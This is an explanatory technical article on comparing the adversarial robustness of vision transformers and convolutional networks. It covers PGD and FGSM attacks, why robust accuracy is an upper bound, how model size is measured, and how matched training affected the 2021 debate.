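# Comparing the adversarial robustness of vision transformers and convolutional networks of different size

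## The attack, the two kinds of network and what a fair comparison means

Modern image classifiers are neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "school bus" or "tabby cat". An attacker who knows a network's weights can make it choose the wrong class by changing the picture's pixels by amounts that a person would not notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when an attacker searches for such pictures.

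Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) dominated computer vision through the 2010s. Vision transformers (ViTs), which take their design from language models, arrived in 2020. In 2021 several research groups tested which family is more robust and reached conflicting answers. Some of the disagreement comes from the networks themselves, but much of it comes from how robustness was measured. The networks differed in size and training, and the same attack can be strong against one network and weak against another.

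### The attack

Write $x$ for an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, $y$ for its true class and $f$ for the classifier. The loss $L(f(x), y)$ is the number that training pushes down; it is large when the classifier gives the true class a low probability. The attacker pushes it up, within a limit:

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(f(x+\delta), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

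Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A common choice is 4/255, which lets each pixel value change by up to four of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest in an ordinary digital image. The attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class.

For a deep network no formula gives the maximum, so the attacker climbs towards it. The standard way to climb is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of robustness research:

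$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)\right)\right)$$

Each step begins with a forward pass, which computes the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient: for every pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function throws away the size of the gradient and keeps its direction, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, the step size $\alpha$. Clipping then pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. The attack repeats this $T$ times, and PGD-40 means 40 steps. (The word "descent" is a little confusing for an attack that goes uphill. It descends on the negative of the loss.)

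The attack can start from the original image or from a random point within the budget. To study how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, two datasets of small images. The runs ended far apart but at very similar loss values, which led the researchers to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The evidence is good for the networks they tested, but these did not include vision transformers, which were introduced three years later.

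A single step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had introduced earlier:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y))$$

A two-pixel image, $x = (0.60, 0.40)$, is enough to show the arithmetic. A linear classifier computes the score $s(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.88$ and predicts class A when the score is positive and class B when it is negative. Here the score is $1.80 - 0.80 - 0.88 = 0.12$, so the classifier predicts A, which we assume is correct. The usual logistic loss rises as the score falls, so the attacker lowers the first pixel, whose weight is positive, and raises the second, whose weight is negative. The budget is 0.03 and the step size is 0.02.

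- Step 1 moves the image to $(0.58, 0.42)$. The score falls to $1.74 - 0.84 - 0.88 = 0.02$, and the classifier still chooses A.
- Step 2 moves it to $(0.56, 0.44)$. Both pixels are now 0.04 from where they began, so clipping returns them to $(0.57, 0.43)$. The score is $1.71 - 0.86 - 0.88 = -0.03$, and the classifier chooses B.

A further step would change nothing, because clipping would return the image to the same corner. No permitted image scores lower, since the largest possible drop is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, $0.03 \times (3 + 2) = 0.15$. FGSM reaches that corner in one step, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that it is exact for logistic regression. On a deep network, the signs of the gradient change as the image moves, so PGD recomputes them at every step.

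An evaluator who stopped after the first step of 0.02 would have recorded this image as correctly classified under attack, even though one more step makes the classifier get it wrong.

### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can check them all, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each of which can change within the budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say that finding the exact worst case is usually intractable in their guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Researchers therefore report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack, and call it "robust accuracy".

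A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that image, because the adversarial example can be inspected, while a failed attack shows only that this attack, with these settings, found no such example. The reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value for the images tested, and a stronger attack tightens it, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) explains.

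PGD's bound is often fairly tight in practice. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Doldo and colleagues report that plain PGD typically comes within 1% of the robust accuracy under an ensemble of attacks that needs much more computation. But the bound can also be loose. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports that, for one classifier of handwritten digits and a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, PGD's bound and a stronger attack's bound differed by over 22 percentage points. Carlini and colleagues also warn of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't lead the attack to them. They conclude that running an existing attack at its default settings is not enough.

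For a single model, a loose bound means an inflated score. For a comparison it can mean the wrong winner. Suppose that PGD overstates the robust accuracy of model A by $g_A$ points and that of model B by $g_B$. Then

$$\text{measured difference} = \text{true difference} + (g_A - g_B)$$

Even a poor attack ranks two models correctly if it overstates their robust accuracy by the same amount. Unequal overstatements can reverse the ranking. For example, a model with a true robust accuracy of 40% and an overstatement of 8 points will measure 48%, and so appear to beat a model with a true robust accuracy of 43% and an overstatement of 2 points, which will measure 45%.

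Published figures contain reversals of this kind. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) attacked a range of models with PGD-40 at a budget of 0.001. The transformer Swin-S classified 40.0% of the test images correctly, and VGG16, an old CNN, classified 26.3% correctly. Under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user, Swin-S fell to 7.9% and VGG16 to 16.7%, so the transformer went from 13.7 points ahead to 8.8 points behind. Each figure is based on 1,000 images, which is too many for sampling noise to explain a swing of that size. PGD-40 had overstated the robustness of Swin-S by at least 32.1 points and that of VGG16 by at least 9.6, and readers could not have detected this from the PGD results alone.

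### How the two kinds of network process an image

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, often three by three, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The weights are the same at every position, so a pattern that produces a strong output in one part of the image does so in any other. Each output depends only on a small neighbourhood of the layer's input, but stacking layers enlarges the area of the image that affects it. After two layers of three-by-three grids, an output depends on a five-by-five patch of the image, and late in the network it depends on most of the image. A final layer turns the result into a score for each class. ResNet, the CNN that most robustness studies use, also adds the input of each block of layers to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable. ConvNeXt is a newer CNN that adopts many of the design choices of transformers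 but not their central operation.

That operation is self-attention, and a ViT applies it to pieces of the picture. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), the network first cuts the image into square patches that do not overlap. It flattens each patch into a list of numbers and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector, the patch embedding. It then adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. The resulting vectors are called tokens, and the rest of the network operates on them. The network also adds a class token, which belongs to no patch, and computes its final answer from that token.

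The tokens then pass through layers that alternate between self-attention and a small ordinary network, which processes each token separately. In self-attention, each token $i$ yields three vectors by multiplication with learned matrices: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The layer's output for token $i$ is a weighted average of the values of all tokens,

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

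where $d$ is the length of the query vector. The weight $a_{ij}$ is large when the query of token $i$ points in a similar direction to the key of token $j$. Several such averages run side by side in each layer. A patch in one corner can thus draw on a patch in the opposite corner in the very first layer, whereas a CNN needs many layers to connect them. The price is that a ViT has to learn from data most of what a CNN has built in about neighbouring pixels, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that it needed large training sets to overtake ResNets.

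Patch size sets the number of tokens. An image of height $H$ and width $W$, cut into patches of $P$ by $P$ pixels, gives

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

A 224-by-224 image gives 196 tokens with patches 16 pixels wide and 49 with patches 32 pixels wide. Model names include the patch width, so ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size with 16-pixel patches. Self-attention compares every token with every other, so four times as many tokens means sixteen times as many comparisons. But the parameter count hardly changes, because the model applies the same learned matrices to every token.

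Two variants appear often in the robustness literature. DeiT is a ViT with a training procedure that needs no images beyond ImageNet. Swin restricts self-attention to local windows and shifts the windows between layers so that information can cross their borders.

These differences in design can also change how well a given attack works. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) attacked ViTs and ResNets with both FGSM and PGD in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*. Among models with a medium amount of training data, the ResNets were more robust to FGSM and the ViTs were more robust to PGD. They think this is probably because the ViT's first layer maps a whole patch at once, so a single gradient describes a pattern coordinated over a wide area, and one step does more damage than it would to a ResNet. The ResNets lose that advantage when the attack takes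 several steps. They did not test this explanation separately, but the change in ranking is an observation that does not depend on it.

### Adversarial training, and why undefended models fail

An undefended model is trained only on ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues explain its weakness as the sum of many small effects. If a linear score has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, a perturbation that moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction changes the score by $\epsilon m n$. In the two-pixel example that was $0.03 \times 2.5 \times 2 = 0.15$. With 150,528 inputs, changes far too small to see can add up to a large change in the score. Random noise of the same size does little harm because its effects mostly cancel, whereas an attack uses the gradient to align the change in every pixel with the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this on a logistic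 regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this, since it rewards the right answer on the training images but not at the points around them. Accuracy therefore collapses at the usual attack budgets. Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three PGD steps to fool an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 4/255. At the same budget, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, measured 0.0% accuracy under attack for both an undefended ResNet-50 and an undefended transformer, DeiT-S.

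Adversarial training is the standard remedy. At each training step, the procedure attacks the current images and then adjusts the weights to classify the attacked versions correctly. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimize the worst-case loss:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \right]$$

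The inner maximization is the attack described at the start of this section. In practice, training solves it only approximately, using a few steps or even one. The paper's best CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of test images correctly under the strongest attacks tried, which is well above zero but still far from safe.

Undefended models all score zero at the usual budget, so researchers who want to compare two architectures must either use a much smaller budget or adversarially train the models first. Shao and colleagues reduced the budget to 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step. Adversarial training allows a comparison at the usual budget, but the result then depends on how well the training procedure suits each network.

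### The dispute of 2021 and three questions inside it

Shao and colleagues reported that ViTs were more robust than CNNs. Bhojanapalli and colleagues made the more guarded claim that, with enough training data, ViTs were at least as robust as ResNets on a broad range of tests. Bai and colleagues objected that such studies had by default compared a ResNet-50 of about 25 million parameters with a ViT-B of about 86 million, and had trained the two on different data with different procedures. They reported that the ViT's advantage disappeared in a matched pair of models.

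That criticism has become the standard view. Mondal and Jagtap (2026) write in their review, *In Transformer We Trust?*, that the early claims often rested on unfair comparisons of large transformers with smaller CNNs. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) also cites the finding that transformers are not inherently more robust under unified training, and adds that the comparisons so far are largely empirical. Both papers rely on Bai and colleagues for this point, so they do not independently confirm it.

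The complaint about size is also only partly fair. The ResNets of Bhojanapalli and colleagues had between 23 million and 965 million parameters, and the largest was bigger than any of their transformers. A later revision of the study by Shao and colleagues includes DeiT-S, with 22 million parameters, which kept 48.9% under PGD-40 at a budget of 0.001, while a ResNet-50 variant with 25 million kept 28.2%. Size cannot explain that gap, but training might, since Shao and colleagues took each model as its designers had tuned it. They did so deliberately, arguing that a common training setup could favour some models. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, take the same position in a study of other kinds of robustness, where they found no clear winner.

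The two camps were to some extent answering different questions. "Which is more robust?" can mean at least three things.

Someone choosing a classifier to deploy wants to know which trained model is more robust. They benefit from that robustness even if it comes from more data or a longer training run. But comparing the trained models does not show whether the architecture, the data or the training caused the difference.

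Which architecture is more robust, all else being equal, is a question about causes. Answering it requires two models of similar size that differ as little as possible apart from their architecture. This is hard because a training procedure that suits a CNN may work very badly for a transformer, so "equal" has to be defined.

*Which model takes more computation to attack?* Suppose one undefended model fails on every image after 3 PGD steps and another after 10, and each step on the second takes four times as much computation. Attacking the second then takes about thirteen times as much computation per image, but both have a true robust accuracy of zero. A study that ran PGD-5 on each would report 0% for the first and 100% for the second, and a reader could easily mistake the difference in computation for a difference in robustness.

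Whichever question they are studying, researchers have to choose one of three standards for how hard to attack each model. In an equal-steps comparison, they attack every model for the same number of steps, as Shao and colleagues did with 40 and Bhojanapalli and colleagues with eight. In an equal-compute comparison, they use the same total computation on every model, so a network whose passes take twice as much computation gets half as many steps. In a converged comparison, they attack each model until more steps, more restarts or a different attack no longer lower its robust accuracy.

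For choosing a model or comparing architectures, running the attack to convergence is the right standard in principle, because both questions concern the worst permitted perturbation, which a fixed number of steps may not find. Even then, the measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value. Equal compute suits the question of how much compute an attacker needs. Equal steps is the easiest standard to run and describe, but it fixes neither the strength of the attack nor the compute it uses.

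## Choosing a measure of size and pairing the models

Evaluators usually pair a transformer with a CNN of the same size, and in the dispute of 2021 "size" meant the number of parameters. Other measures, such as the amount of arithmetic needed to process one image, give different pairs. Two vision transformers with nearly the same number of parameters can differ fourfold in arithmetic, so no single CNN can match both transformers on both parameters and arithmetic.

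### What each measure counts and misses

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Their count is easy to look up, is the same on every machine and indicates how much memory the model takes to store. But it doesn't measure how often the network uses each parameter. Both kinds of network reuse parameters across the image, so two networks with equal counts can do very different amounts of computation. A larger count also doesn't guarantee a better classifier. In the tables of Shao and colleagues, VGG16 has 138 million parameters and classifies 71.6% of unaltered images correctly, while ResNet-18 has 12 million and classifies 70.0% correctly.

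FLOPs are the arithmetic operations in one forward pass on one image. This count does not depend on the hardware either, but *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) points out that it has no formal, universal definition. Some researchers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations and others count them as one, which changes the total by a factor of about two. *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition* (Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) counts them as one and calls this common practice. The commonly cited figure of about 4.1 billion for ResNet-50 uses the same convention. An evaluator who takes the two models' FLOPs from different papers should check that both papers count in the same way.

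A network with fewer FLOPs is not always faster. *Design Automation for Fast, Lightweight, and Effective Deep Learning Models* (2022) lists factors that the count leaves out, including memory access time and how much of the work can run in parallel. In a table in *Vision Transformers in 2022* (2022), CaiT-S/36, a transformer with 36 narrow layers, needs 48 billion FLOPs and processes 24 images per second, while ViT-L/16, with 24 wider layers, needs 191 billion but processes 31.5. Layers run one after another, so depth adds time that FLOPs do not measure.

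Throughput, the number of images processed per second, measures speed directly, but it also depends on the processor, the software and the batch size. *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning* (2021) had to convert the throughputs in different papers to a common scale, using the one architecture timed in all of them. Throughput is a sound basis for comparison only when one team times every model on the same machine.

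Activation memory holds the intermediate outputs that a network must keep for the backward pass of each PGD step, and it can limit how many images an evaluator attacks at once. Parameter count is a poor guide to activation memory. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that reuses one set of parameters in many layers, so it has few parameters but still has to store every layer's output. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that large ViTs fit bigger batches on a processor than comparable ResNets. Memory use affects how long an evaluation takes, but it is not a reason to pair two models.

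Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, is a result rather than a measure of size. Matching models on it is still useful because it sets a ceiling on robust accuracy, since an image that the model gets wrong before the attack also counts as a failure after it. But clean accuracy also depends on how a model is trained. DeiT-S reaches 79.8% with the training recipe that its designers, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), describe in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, and 76.8% with the shorter one that Bai and colleagues used. Models with equal clean accuracy can also differ greatly in size and training data. In the study by Shao and colleagues, a transformer called ViT-S/16 and a ResNet-50 variant both score 77.6%, but the transformer has about twice as many parameters and its training included an additional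 dataset of 14 million images.

### Equal parameters and four times the arithmetic

Pinto and colleagues give the clearest case against relying on parameters alone. ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 have about 307 million and 305 million parameters, but a forward pass takes about 15 billion FLOPs in the first and 61 billion in the second. ViT-L/16 uses patches half as wide, so it processes four times as many per image, but the parameter count barely changes because the same weights are applied to every patch.

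Let $K$ be the number of layers and $D$ the length of each token's vector. As before, $P$ is the patch width and $N$ the number of patches, and the class token makes $N+1$ tokens in all. In each layer, self-attention has four matrices of $D \times D$ entries: one each for queries, keys and values, and one that combines the results. The small network that follows widens each vector from $D$ to $4D$ and narrows it again, which takes another $8D^2$ entries. The patch embedding has $3P^2D$, since a patch has three colour values per pixel. Leaving out some small terms,

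$$\text{parameters} \approx 12KD^2 + 3P^2D$$

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 12KD^2(N+1) + 2KD(N+1)^2 + 3P^2DN$$

Only the second formula includes the number of patches. Its first term comes from passing every token through every matrix, and its squared term comes from comparing all tokens with one another and averaging their values.

Both ViT-L models have 24 layers and vectors of length 1,024, so $12KD^2$ is 302 million for each. The patch embedding adds 0.8 million parameters with 16-pixel patches and 3.1 million with 32-pixel patches, which is why the model that needs less arithmetic has slightly more parameters. A 224-by-224 image gives ViT-L/16 197 tokens and ViT-L/32 only 50:

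- For ViT-L/16 the three terms are 59.5, 1.9 and 0.15 billion, or about 61.5 billion in all.
- For ViT-L/32 they are 15.1, 0.12 and 0.15 billion, or about 15.4 billion.

From ViT-L/32 to ViT-L/16, the arithmetic for comparing tokens grows about sixteenfold, but it makes up only 3% of ViT-L/16's total, so the total grows about fourfold. The extra arithmetic improves accuracy. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained both models on ImageNet alone, ViT-L/16 classified 76.5% of the test images correctly and ViT-L/32 classified 71.2%.

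Dehghani and colleagues compared versions of ViT-B with different patch sizes. As the patches shrink from 64 pixels wide to 8, the FLOPs rise from 0.93 billion to 78.5 billion while the parameters fall from 95.3 million to 86.5 million. Ranking these models by parameters would therefore reverse their order by computation.

### Names are not sizes

Each research group sets its own scale for labels such as "tiny", "small" and "large", so models with the same label can differ in size. Shao and colleagues' ViT-S/16 has eight layers and 49 million parameters. DeiT-S is also labelled "small" and also uses 16-pixel patches, but it has twelve much narrower layers and 22 million parameters, less than half as many.

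ResNet names can also mislead, because the number gives the depth, not the width. Pinto and colleagues tested BiT, a family of ResNets that includes R50×1, with 25 million parameters, and R50×3, which has three times as many channels in each layer and 217 million parameters. "Swin-T" normally means the smallest Swin model, but Shao and colleagues use it for the whole Swin family, and the model in their main tables is Swin-S.

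The sizes in the table are for 224-by-224 images, with a multiplication and its addition counted as one operation. Unmarked figures come from the papers led by Dehghani, Pinto, Shao and Touvron, and from the survey *Lightweight Deep Learning for Resource-Constrained Environments* (2024). Figures marked ≈ come from adding up the layers of the standard architecture, as in the ViT-L example. Published parameter counts for the same model often differ by a million or two.

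| Model | Kind | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CNN | 12 | ≈ 1.8 |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 25.5 | 4.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | CNN | ≈ 29 | ≈ 4.5 |
| ConvNeXt-S | CNN | ≈ 50 | ≈ 8.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | CNN | 88 | ≈ 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 196 | ≈ 34.4 |
| DeiT-Ti | transformer | 5 | ≈ 1.3 |
| DeiT-S | transformer | 22 | 4.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | transformer | 88 | 4.4 |
| ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B | transformer | 87 | 17.6 |
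| ViT-L/32 | transformer | 307 | 15 |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 305 | 61 |
| Swin-T | transformer | ≈ 28 | ≈ 4.5 |
| Swin-S | transformer | 50 | ≈ 8.7 |
| Swin-B | transformer | 87 | ≈ 15.4 |
| Swin-L | transformer | 195 | ≈ 34.5 |

Some pairs are similar in size on both measures. Swin and ConvNeXt match almost exactly at all four sizes, and ResNet-50 is close to DeiT-S. Touvron and colleagues also pair DeiT-Ti with ResNet-18, but that match is much looser because DeiT-Ti has less than half the parameters.

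ViT-B/32 uses about as many FLOPs as ResNet-50 but has three and a half times as many parameters, so whether the two are the same size depends on the measure.

### Is parameter count good enough?

Bai and colleagues chose ResNet-50 and DeiT-S because the two have similar numbers of parameters, about 25 and 22 million, and nearly equal clean accuracy, 76.9% and 76.8%. Their FLOPs are also close. In the default pairing that they criticized, ResNet-50 against ViT-B/16, the transformer has many more parameters and needs more than four times as many FLOPs.

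Pinto and colleagues object to the reasoning behind such matches. A network's capacity, roughly the range of functions it can learn, depends on how its layers fit together as well as on how many parameters they contain. A network with a single, very wide hidden layer can in theory approximate most functions of interest, but in practice it does worse than a deep network with the same number of parameters or fewer. They add two examples from their own experiments:

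- BiT-R152×4 has 936 million parameters and BiT-R152×2 has 232 million, but the larger model's advantage is often marginal.
- ConvNeXt-B beats BiT-R152×4 on almost every test with less than a tenth of its parameters, although both are CNNs.

The BiT example is weaker than it sounds. With the preprocessing recommended for each model, quadrupling the parameters raises ImageNet accuracy only from 84.2% to 84.5%. But it raises accuracy substantially, from 53.0% to 58.5%, on ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs chosen because a ResNet misclassifies them.

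The ConvNeXt example shows that parameter count cannot predict performance across designs. An evaluator can still match models by parameter count, because doing so need not assume that equal counts give equal performance. If they always did, there would be no effect of architecture to measure. Matching holds the parameter count fixed, and the comparison shows how well each design performs with that number of parameters. The objection does, however, rule out claiming that two matched models have equal capacity.

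Could a better measure of capacity replace the parameter count? Pinto and colleagues tried two popular candidates. To compute Path-Norm, one squares every weight in the trained network, feeds in an image whose values are all 1 and adds up the class scores. The other, log-Spec-Fro, combines the weight matrices $W_i$ of the layers:

$$\log\left(\prod_i \|W_i\|_2^2 \; \sum_i \frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}\right)$$

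Here $\|W_i\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $W_i$ can stretch a vector, and $\|W_i\|_F^2$ is the sum of its squared entries. The product is large when signals can grow greatly as they pass through the network. Each term of the sum is large when $W_i$ acts strongly in many directions.

Neither Path-Norm nor log-Spec-Fro worked as a measure of size. Path-Norm ranged from 72 to 298 for the BiT models but stayed between −1 and 1 for every ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin model with the same pre-training. The worst case was Swin-B, which had a Path-Norm of 0.04 and a log-Spec-Fro of 34 after pre-training on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million images. After training on ImageNet alone, it had values of −315 and 381. A measure of size should not change this much when only the training differs.

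The negative values also suggest that Path-Norm does not work properly on these networks. In a plain, older network, the score cannot be negative because it is computed with squared weights and an all-ones image. Transformers and ConvNeXt contain normalization layers that subtract an average, which probably makes the negative scores possible. Pinto and colleagues conclude that the two measures are no more useful than the parameter count for comparing different families. That conclusion is fair, but it does not rule out a better measure. Dehghani and colleagues call comparing capacity across architectures an open research problem.

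### Which measure for which question

Someone choosing a classifier to deploy should consider the models that fit the time per image and memory available on the machine that will run it. Pinto and colleagues make the same point about practitioners, who look for the best model that satisfies their constraints, whatever its parameter count. There is no need to match the models within those limits, so the choice can go to the one with the best combination of clean and robust accuracy.

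The question about architecture requires models matched on both parameters and FLOPs, because two models can be equal on one measure and differ on the other. If no such pair exists, the evaluator can run two comparisons, one at equal parameters and one at equal FLOPs, and see whether the answer changes. Shrinking a model until its FLOPs match can leave it with too little capacity to be a serious competitor. Dehghani and colleagues describe a language-model study where this happened to the baseline, which was cut to 20 million parameters to equalize computation, while the proposed model had 425 million.

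The computation or measured time for a forward and a backward pass is the relevant measure of an attack's computational demands. The number of parameters matters only to the extent that it affects this measure.

### Comparing curves instead of pairs

Even a well-matched pair is only one transformer and one CNN. Either may be unusually good or bad for its family, perhaps because of how long its designers spent tuning it.

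Radosavovic and colleagues measured how misleading it can be to compare only the best networks, using the clean error of small CNNs on CIFAR-10. They drew two sets of networks at random from the same family of ResNets, one of 100 and one of 1,000, and compared the best network in each. Over 5,000 repetitions, the larger set had the better winner 90% of the time. Comparing only the winners would have suggested that one design was superior, but the full distributions of errors were practically indistinguishable. *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020) uses the same method of comparing distributions.

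Radosavovic and colleagues recommend comparing between 100 and 1,000 networks per family, which is impractical when each one needs adversarial training on ImageNet. As a compromise, the evaluator can attack several sizes from each family and plot robust accuracy against parameters and, separately, against FLOPs. If one family's curve lies clearly above the other's in both plots, the conclusion does not depend on the measure of size or on a single pair of models. Swin and ConvNeXt can be compared this way at four matched sizes.

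The curves may also cross, in which case comparing a single pair of models gives an answer that holds only near their size. Dehghani and colleagues found a similar crossover in the clean accuracy of ViTs, where widening the network worked better at small parameter or FLOP budgets and deepening it worked better at larger ones.

Comparing curves of error against model size controls for size but not for training. Bhojanapalli and colleagues plotted the error of ViTs and ResNets against parameter count on corrupted images and other unusual photographs. The ViTs gained more from added size than the ResNets did after pre-training on 300 million images, but not after pre-training on ImageNet-21k.

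## Matching the training or taking each model at its best

Two networks of the same size can still differ in their training recipes and training images, and both affect robustness. Some researchers therefore train the two networks as similarly as they can. Others take each network as its designers trained it, because they doubt that one recipe can suit both. Bai and colleagues made the best-known attempt at matched training and found nearly identical robustness.

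### The tie between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S

Bai and colleagues trained both networks on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the training images), starting from the standard recipe for each network's family. ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, a learning rate that dropped tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 90, and no regularization except weight decay. DeiT-S used AdamW, which scales each parameter's update separately, with a smoothly falling learning rate. It also used three strong augmentations: RandAug, which distorts an image at random; MixUp, which blends two images; and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another. DeiT normally trains for 300 epochs with three further regularization techniques, which Bai and colleagues dropped because they seemed excessive for such a short run.

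For adversarial training, Bai and colleagues attacked the training images with one-step PGD at a budget of 4/255, which takes little compute and had already been used by other researchers. ResNet-50 trained normally, but DeiT-S collapsed and scored about 4% under PGD-5. They thought strong augmentation and the attack together made the images too hard to learn from. When they phased the augmentation in over the first ten epochs, for example by raising RandAug's distortion strength from 1 to 9, DeiT-S reached about 44%.

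On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, DeiT-S kept 40.32% under PGD-100 and ResNet-50 kept 32.26%. A paper that stopped there would have counted in favour of transformers. Bai and colleagues went on to ask what the ResNet could borrow from the transformer, and the answer turned out to be its activation function, the simple nonlinear function that a network applies to individual numbers between its layers. ResNets use ReLU and transformers use GELU:

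$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. ReLU and GELU have similar curves, but the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, whereas the slope of GELU changes smoothly. Adversarial training uses gradients both to construct the attack and to update the weights. With ReLU, a tiny change to the image can switch parts of the network on or off and change the gradient abruptly. Earlier work had argued that this weakens adversarial training.

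With GELU, ResNet-50's robust accuracy rose to 40.27% under PGD-100, and from 26.41% to 35.51% under AutoAttack. DeiT-S scored 35.50% under AutoAttack, a difference of about five images in 50,000. Clean accuracy was close too, at 67.4% for the ResNet and 66.5% for DeiT-S. Sampling noise on each robust accuracy is about 0.2 points, so the two models are indistinguishable on these images. But Bai and colleagues report only one score per model, and retraining either model could easily have changed its score by more than the gap between the two.

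### How far the match went

The two models in the tie had similar sizes, the same data, the same number of epochs, the same training attack and the same activation function. They still had different optimizers, learning-rate schedules and augmentation. Bai and colleagues did try to swap the recipes, with these results under PGD-100:

| Network | CNN recipe | Transformer recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 32.26% | Collapsed with AdamW; unstable with strong augmentation |
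| ResNet-50 with GELU | 40.27% | No result reported |
| DeiT-S | 31.9% | 40.32% |

The GELU ResNet trained with the CNN recipe ties with DeiT-S trained with the transformer recipe. If both networks use the CNN recipe, the GELU ResNet leads by 8.4 points. If both use the transformer's optimizer, DeiT-S wins by default, because the only reported attempt to train a ResNet with it failed. Under either shared recipe, the clear winner would therefore have been the family that the recipe came from.

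Bai and colleagues give two reasons why the CNN recipe hurt DeiT-S, which also lost 6.6 points of clean accuracy. The first is that transformers overfit without strong augmentation. The second is that gradient sizes vary so much between parameters in the attention layers that SGD, which uses one learning rate for all of them, works badly.

Bai and colleagues also gave DeiT-S a remedy designed for its particular failure, but they describe no attempt to phase in augmentation for the ResNet or to combine AdamW with GELU, either of which might have worked. They trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary images with the complete DeiT-S recipe and got 76.3% clean accuracy, so the incompatibility seems to come from adversarial training.

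In their experiment, replacing ReLU closes an eight-point gap that one might otherwise have credited to self-attention. This is good evidence against that explanation, but weaker evidence that the two families are equal under equal training, because neither the optimizer nor the augmentation carried over, and an activation function is part of the network rather than of its training. The abstract's claim that CNNs can match transformers if they "properly adopt Transformers' training recipes" therefore isn't quite accurate.

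The Texture Patch Attack shows the effect of the training recipe more clearly. It covers up to a tenth of the image with textured patches instead of changing every pixel slightly. Against it, Bai and colleagues' undefended DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and their undefended ResNet-50 only 19.7%. Training the ResNet with CutMix raised its accuracy to 49.1%, which eliminated the transformer's 28-point advantage without any change to the CNN's architecture. Adding RandAug raised accuracy further, to 52.4%. CutMix pastes pieces of one picture into another, so it is not surprising that it prepares a network for patches.

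### The case for leaving the recipes alone

Shao and colleagues left each model as its designers had tuned it, because a common recipe might favour one side. Pinto and colleagues did the same. They argue that Bai and colleagues, by shortening DeiT's training and removing some of its regularization, brought the transformer down to the CNN's level and made it perform significantly worse than it should. Their own tests did not involve PGD, but their objection applies to any comparison that includes a model trained below its potential.

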